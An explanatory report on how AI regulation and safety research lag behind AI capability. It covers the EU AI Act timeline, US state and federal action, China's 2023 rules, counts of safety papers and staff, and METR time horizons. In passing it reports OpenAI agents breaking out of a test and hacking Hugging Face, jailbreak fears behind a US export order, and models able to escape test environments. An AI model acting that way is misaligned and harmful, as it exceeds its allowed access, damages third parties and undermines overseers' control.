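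| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | December 2022 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 (enforceable a year later) | 2 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The table includes no US federal statute because, by December 2026, Congress had not passed one on the safety of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. AI changed a great deal between the dates in the table.

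| Date | Legal step | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs for developers whom OpenAI has admitted from a waiting list |
| December 2022 | EU governments add general-purpose AI | ChatGPT is six days old |
| April to August 2023 | China drafts and applies its measures | GPT-4 scores well on law and medical exams |
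| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act | Chatbots take speech and images as well as text |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Experimental models have just solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | California and New York sign their laws, and California's takes effect | AI agents write and test software for hours with little supervision |
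| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI models have broken out of a test and hacked another company |

### The EU's late addition

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, sorted AI systems by use in its proposal of 21 April 2021. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and put most duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores exams, screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Those providers would have to manage risks, meet data-quality requirements and assess a system before selling it. This approach suits a system with one job, but it did not fit the large language models people were about to adopt, which can draft a poem, a contract or a computer program and so have no single use to classify. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) pointed out that the proposal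 did not define general-purpose AI.

National governments had noticed the omission before ChatGPT. The Council, which represents them, added a title on general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so its success cannot have prompted the change. A dispute followed about how strict the rules should be. In the last weeks of negotiation, in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, and AI companies lobbied to keep the models out of the Act. The negotiators reached a deal that December, a year after the Council's addition.

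Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regulators presume that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a fixed number, like those in the American ozone table, but the Commission can change it without a new Act.

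### Postponed before it applied

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them. The European Parliament and Council adopted the change on 8 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It gives providers of stand-alone systems sixteen more months and providers of AI built into products such as medical devices one more year.

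In the preamble, the legislators explained the delay by noting that the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a point of contact for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

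Standards normally arrive late. Meserole estimates that the international standard on AI risk took four to five years, and he seems to mean ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023. If he is right, work on it began in 2018 or early 2019, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose stories tended to become incoherent within a page. By publication, ChatGPT had 100 million users. The standard was late but not obsolete, because it adapts a general method for identifying, assessing and treating risks and doesn't depend on any one kind of model. The EU needs more specific standards, which are harder to write and become outdated sooner.

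Slowness explains why providers would have struggled to comply in August 2026, but legislators chose to postpone the duties because they judged that compliance without standards would cost too much. They could have let the duties start and left regulators and courts to interpret them, as American judges have done with the Sherman Act. They also passed the postponement in less than eight months, whereas the AI Act had taken more than three years. The comparison slightly overstates their speed, since a short amendment is easier to negotiate than a whole code. Still, the EU can evidently legislate in less than three years when a deadline is close and most of the parties want the same thing.

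The legislators who gave high-risk providers more time used the same regulation to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and the ban applies from December 2026. Legislators could therefore fill a gap quickly when the harm was obvious and few people would defend it.

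The postponement will also let more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption that continues after the start date. If a provider has lawfully put a single unit of a system on the market before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but other systems have no such deadline.

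### A year of duties without powers

Providers of general-purpose AI models had to comply with the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. Legislators planned this gap. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the one-year delay and notes that most of the relevant providers signed a code of practice on how to comply. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

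Days before the year ended, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would evaluate frontier models had 36 staff.

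The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

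The EU can question AI providers more easily than it can check their answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing use and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The EU now has a rule and the power to enforce it, but it may not yet have the staff or technical means to do so.

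### California and New York

American states went from proposal to application faster than the EU, partly because they required less of developers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. They don't need official approval to release a model. The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Few people would have thought to include these risks in 2021, so legislating later gave lawmakers a better idea of what to regulate, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict.

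SB 53's short timetable leaves out an earlier attempt. In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT appeared, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. The extra year came from his veto, not from a slow legislature. Newsom signed further AI bills in 2026, but none restored the "kill switch" requirement, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029.

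New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027. Most of the 22 months between its introduction and that date went to negotiating with the governor and giving companies notice.

California also defines frontier models by a fixed amount of training computation, 10^26 operations. A state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation, California will need a new bill to change its threshold, whereas the European Commission could change its own threshold itself.

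### Washington

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so slow institutions cannot explain the gap this left. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) quotes the aim of his replacement order, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

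The next dispute was over whether states could regulate AI. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove his provision, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Semafor attributed the failure of that year's effort to opposition among Republicans.

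After Congress refused to override state AI laws by statute, Trump tried to do so by order. In December 2025 he told federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit their access to some federal funds (Mollenkamp, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a fuller plan, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", to bar states from regulating AI development, and to create no new federal body to write rules for AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud and the protection of children. The national standard would be "minimally burdensome" and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

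This was a decision not to regulate. The policymakers behind it argued that fifty different state laws would hinder American competitiveness, which makes rivalry with other countries one cause of the gap. They also preferred existing agencies with expertise in a sector over a new agency that would have to build expertise in every sector. Easterbrook's argument against a special law for cyberspace supports that approach for AI in medicine or banking. It is less persuasive for a frontier model that belongs to no sector, since no existing agency is clearly responsible for it.

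Some senators wanted to go much further. In September 2026 they were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that the senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, but that two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate.

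These failures came from disagreement rather than slowness or a shared decision to leave AI alone. Ogburn saw disagreement obstruct compensation for injured workers too. Congress can be fairly quick when few members object. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, was first introduced in June 2024, and the president signed it in May 2025.

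### China's measures of 2023

On 11 April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must take responsibility for the content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot to the general public on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect.

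The agencies moved quickly partly because they did not need a legislature to vote. They could also reuse a registration system from the rules they had written in 2022 for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. They loosened their first draft, which would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version only requires companies to take effective steps to improve that accuracy, and it exempts systems that the public cannot use.

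China's speed is not directly comparable with the EU's, because Chinese agencies issued interim measures on one kind of AI while EU legislators wrote a statute covering nearly all of it. The Chinese rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and officials who want to control speech have a strong reason to act before a chatbot becomes popular. Still, China's example shows that a state can regulate generative AI in time.

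### The American order of June 2026

American officials acted even faster when they took two leading AI models off the market. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

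The withdrawal lasted eighteen days. Mythos 5 returned to a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the controls ended on 30 June, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The department needed no new law because it used an existing power over exports, but that power fitted the problem badly. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards against misuse. But they based the order on nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check in real time, so Americans lost access along with everyone else.

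Anthropic argued that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the danger, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

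In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators accepted that the officials might have had real security concerns, but objected to opaque, case-by-case decisions. They asked for public standards, advance notice, a chance for companies to submit evidence, and a way to appeal. These resemble the procedures that McGarity and Pierce blamed for slowing American agencies. The order took only hours partly because the department followed none of these procedures in public. A statute requiring them would make the next order fairer but slower.

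Anthropic agreed afterwards to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Executive Order 14409 offers all developers such reviews on a voluntary basis. Through the order, Anthropic's promise and a White House accord in September, the administration has set some expectations that Congress has not made binding.

### Is the gap growing?

Zweifel-Keegan's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?* quotes Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which describes "a widening gap" between AI's abilities and people's readiness to manage them. Some of the index's figures suggest such a gap. Two major databases recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. But incidents would rise with use even if oversight kept pace, and other figures in the index improved. The share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24 to 11 percent in 2025, and the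 number of AI governance jobs grew by 17 percent.

The legal dates do not show a steadily lengthening lag. Legislators in California and New York started in 2025 and took one to two years to get from proposal to application, while the EU's started in 2021 and took 63 months to reach enforceable duties for frontier models. If some quantity doubles every six months, it grows 4-fold during California's year and more than 1,000-fold during the EU's 63 months. Part of the difference comes from scope, since a short law about disclosure is easier to pass than a code that covers hiring, credit and medical devices. Legislators can keep up with AI more easily by writing narrow laws, and the protections that the EU has postponed until 2027 and 2028 are the broader ones.

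## How much research goes into AI safety, compared with capability?

People can measure the effort that goes into AI safety research by counting papers, staff and money. They can't date its lag behind AI capability as they can date a late law, because no formal event marks when researchers understand a new model. Of the three measures of effort, papers are the best documented. Most AI papers are still about something other than safety, but safety's share has risen quickly.

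### Papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their leading work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class covers frontier models and misalignment (the pursuit of unintended goals). The language model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

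It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research, and most of them are recent.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share | Other papers minus safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,683 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,617 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,612 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,902 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,417 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,165 |
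| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 10,761 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 9,981 |

The number of other papers per safety paper fell from 299 in 2019 to 11 in 2026. Yet the gap between the two counts, shown in the last column, mostly grows. For example, if safety papers rise from 1 in 100 to 10 in 200, their share grows from 1 to 5 percent, but the gap also grows, from 98 papers (99 minus 1) to 180 (190 minus 10). In a growing field, the gap keeps widening until safety makes up at least half of the additional papers. Between 2023 and 2025 the three conferences added 5,630 papers a year, of which 643, or 11 percent, were about safety.

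The gap appears to fall in 2026 only because one conference is missing from that year's data. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted 7,033 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2025, so the gap at those two conferences was at most 7,033 that year. By 2026 it had risen to 9,981.

As with slow lawmaking, the absolute gap between capability and safety research is more alarming than safety's share of the total, but the share is more useful. The relevant measure is the amount of safety work per advance in capability if each advance creates new safety problems, or the total number of safety papers if safety is a fixed list of problems. Neither view gives a reason to subtract the number of safety papers from the number of capability papers.

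Silva also offers a check on the trend. She classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them devoted to AI ethics, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Both studies arrived at 1.5 percent for 2023, but both relied on DeepSeek models and could share their mistakes. Silva also ran samples through Google's Gemma. The two models agreed in 98 percent of cases about whether a paper belonged under safety or ethics at all, and in 85 percent about whether that concern was a real aim of the paper or a side note. A human reviewer checked 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with DeepSeek's on 96.

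### What the safety papers study and who writes them

Four subjects account for 73 percent of the safety papers in the three-conference study.

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Protect models against inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
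| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI work that people cannot easily check | 164 |
| Eleven other subjects | | 267 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The research most directly relevant to catastrophe is scarce. The study found 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on models that scheme or deceive, and nine on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is untrustworthy. Only three were about biological risk.

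These small numbers are less reliable than the totals. Silva covered more than three times as many conferences, though not those of 2026, and found only 11 papers on dangerous capabilities. The difference probably reflects what each study chose to count more than what researchers did. Researchers also publish much of their safety work as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, which neither study counted, so nine conference papers on control don't prove that hardly anyone works on it. The three-conference study presents its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream research, and warns against reading them as the size of the safety field.

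To learn who was responsible for the growth, the team searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organizations and funders. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection to at least one. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is probably too high relative to DeepMind's, because the classifier applied a looser test to organizations that are not companies. When any affiliation is counted, DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, more often than any other funder, in 120 papers.

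In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a listed organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text did, or 16 percent. Most of the new safety papers come from researchers outside the small community that had specialized in safety. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change that conclusion.

### Where the 2 percent figure comes from

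The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gives a lower estimate, that safety makes up 2 percent of AI research. For ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, analysts used a trained classifier to find about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 in a very large collection of academic work. They defined safety very broadly and counted only articles with English titles and abstracts.

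Newer figures imply a share nearer 3 percent. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, 21 percent of the world total. ETO also counts 261,681 articles by American authors on AI of any kind, 14 percent of the world total. That works out to about 56,000 safety articles among some 1.9 million AI articles worldwide. In the same data, the share is 4.5 percent for the United States and 1.5 percent for China.

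ETO's safety share is lower than its broad definition of safety might suggest, compared with the conference studies, because its denominator is even broader. The denominator includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Most of this research was not intended to make AI systems more capable. The conference figures have a milder version of the same problem, since "everything except safety" includes ethics and reliability. None of these percentages is strictly a ratio of safety research to capability research.

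ETO's data also suggest that the 25-fold rise at the conferences overstates the change in what researchers do. From 2019 to 2024, American safety articles grew by 66 percent and American AI articles by 35 percent, so safety's share of AI articles rose by about a quarter. In China, safety articles grew by 365 percent and AI articles by 119 percent, so the share roughly doubled.

Definitions probably explain much of the difference. Silva counts research on "highly capable systems" as safety and research on the robustness of narrow models as reliability, and the three-conference study similarly defines safety around frontier models. Someone who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 may have moved from reliability to safety without changing speciality. ETO's broad count could include both projects. The rise at the conferences reflects both new effort and existing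 effort redirected to frontier models.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on at most a tenth of the safety papers at the three conferences, although they build many of the models that worry people. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) examined what they publish on their own websites, using 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onward. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

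That last result surprised Finke, and it may not be real. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which his program had not searched. They added that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The samples are small, and the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Finke also acknowledged that counting posts on a company's front page is different from counting entries in an index of papers.

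A more basic objection from the same discussion is that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but have little reason to hide most safety research. A company that completed 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and published five of each, would seem from its publications to divide its effort evenly. Safety's share of those publications would rise if the company withheld more of its capability research, even if it did no more safety work.

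There are signs of such secrecy. Industry now produces more than 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) records a steep fall in DeepMind's publications on generative AI between 2020 and 2024. It also finds that safety and reliability made up 20 percent of generative-AI papers from the companies it covers (255 of 1,272) and 14 percent of those from universities (438 of 3,140), with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions. Companies may be more interested in safety than universities are, or they may be withholding more of their other research.

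Secrecy cannot explain the rise in safety's share of conference papers, however. ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, of which 999 were on safety. For those 999 to be only 0.3 percent of research, as in 2019, there would have to be about 300,000 papers in total. Even to lower the share to its 2024 level, companies would have to be withholding about as many papers as the two conferences accepted.

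The absolute number of company safety papers was small until recently. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a report shared by Stein-Perlman, searched for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It included 80, or fewer than three a month from the three companies combined.

### People

Organizations that work on AI safety had roughly 600 full-time technical staff in 2025, and about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy, judging by their team pages and published work. The number of technical staff has grown by about a fifth a year since 2010, far more slowly than the number of safety papers at the conferences. That fits the finding that most new safety papers come from people outside these organizations. The estimate leaves out many university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a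 safety group, and it includes only 15 technical safety staff for OpenAI, 30 for DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic.

A newspaper estimate for the companies is several times higher. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

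The 3.4 percent figure can be traced to Olson, but Mentat notes that it is unclear what the figure counts. Alignment researchers, red-teamers, moderators and policy staff could all qualify as safety staff. The denominator is every employee, including salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of the research staff could be considerably higher. The figure supports little more than the claim that safety teams are a small part of these companies. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, which made such counts harder.

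Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that there are 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers worldwide, at a cost of $550 million to $1.3 billion. The headcount deserves less trust because a source check found that its supporting footnote leads to a 2023 article, which mentions a few thousand people working on major AI risks in general. The headcount therefore lacks a proper source, as does any ratio of safety to capability researchers based on it.

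### Money

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers, whose safety grants add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million of the 2025 total and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The totals are approximate because some funders pass money to others on the list and several entries are guesses. For example, the $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy is double its growth in the first half of 2026.

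Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is more than 500 times the $550 million, but the two figures measure different things. The larger is investment in AI businesses, which build and sell products as well as do research. The smaller covers grants in several countries and leaves out government programmes and the AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, whose salaries and computing time may well cost more than some of the grantmakers on the list give away. A fair ratio would divide the companies' safety research budgets by their capability research budgets, but no published figure comes close to that.

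### Why it is hard to say what counts as safety

Even with access to every budget, it would be hard to divide spending between safety and capability, because the same work often serves both purposes. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This makes a chatbot less likely to explain how to build a weapon, but it also makes it much better at following ordinary instructions, so companies would use the method even if they cared nothing about safety. Interpretability research also serves both purposes, since an engineer who knows why a model fails can often make it safer and more useful.

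The counts depend heavily on how safety research is defined. In the three-conference study, removing alignment training would lower safety's share for the whole period from 4.2 to 3.4 percent, and removing adversarial robustness as well would lower it to 2.8 percent. Counting only dangerous-capability tests, scheming, control and biological risk would leave 101 papers, or 0.2 percent. The rise over time depends less on the definition. Removing adversarial robustness, for example, would make the rise steeper, because it was a larger part of safety research in the early years.

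Silva argues that the definition is too narrow, because reserving the word "safety" for catastrophic risks treats harm to Black people as a lesser problem. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers she identified mention race. Studies showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English count as ethics, even though safety measures cause the harm. Silva concedes that her own definitions partly produce this division, so she also examined the wording of the abstracts. Only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. Counting ethics as safety would raise safety's share for 2025 from 6.4 to 12.4 percent.

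### Effort and the lag

The paper counts are evidence against one version of the pacing problem, in which researchers publish more and more on capability while safety's small share of papers stays flat or shrinks. That share rose under both narrow and broad definitions of safety. The number of safety papers at the three conferences roughly doubled each year on average between 2019 and 2026. If progress in safety has nonetheless been "linear at best", as Yampolskiy said, the average safety paper must now add much less than it used to.

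Counting papers shows how much work is being done, but not how much is being learned. Many papers could repeat one another, or test models that companies have already replaced by the time a conference accepts the paper. Nobody knows what share of research would need to go to safety, either. If a single cheap method could protect many generations of models, 3 percent might be plenty, but if the central problems are very hard, half might be too little.

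The figures are weakest for the companies that decide how fast frontier AI advances. People debating whether those companies have reasons to underfund safety have to do so without knowing how much the companies fund it. The companies could provide that information by publishing how they divide researchers' time and computing power, and what they count as safety.

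## Are safety methods falling behind what AI can do?

Safety methods can fall behind even while the number of safety papers doubles every year, if AI systems become harder to keep safe faster than researchers learn how to do it. Researchers have a fairly good measure of what AI can do but no agreed measure of how well they can keep it safe.

### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.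 A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon, the length at which the chance is 50 percent, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents (models that take actions on a computer) are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

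The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold a year from 2019 through 2025.

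The individual estimates are less certain than the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95 percent confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

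### Checkable tasks and messy ones

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Most paid work lacks both features, and models do worse at it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that take people two to four hours. That implies a horizon of very roughly two to four hours on real research at OpenAI, perhaps a tenth of the 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks. The agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

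Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses in-house figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts are far too high. One estimate, extrapolated from benchmark scores, is that the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. By his calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is harsh because it sets an extrapolation against real work, and critics have objected that some in-house tasks may be impossible for anyone. A large gap would remain even after a generous correction.

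Naam's argument is better evidence about when AI will replace researchers than about when it will become dangerous, because some of the most worrying things an agent can do are also the easiest to check. An attempt to break into a computer, for example, either works or fails, so developers can train and test models on hacking as they do on coding. A model could therefore be mediocre at office work and still very good at escaping a test environment.

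### AI that helps to build AI

The doubling time may keep shrinking because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

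*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes what METR staff found when they examined Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

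Outsiders cannot properly check whether AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping rival developers. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued at its usual rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

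A doubling of speed doesn't prove that the speed will double again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still hold them back later. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion in capability would follow.

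### What safety researchers can do so far

Proponents of interpretability have long hoped that it will reveal a model's aims, so that nobody has to infer them from its behaviour. Progress has been slower than they wanted. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. In an earlier talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a similar change in his own team's work and recommended that researchers test their methods on practical safety problems in current models.

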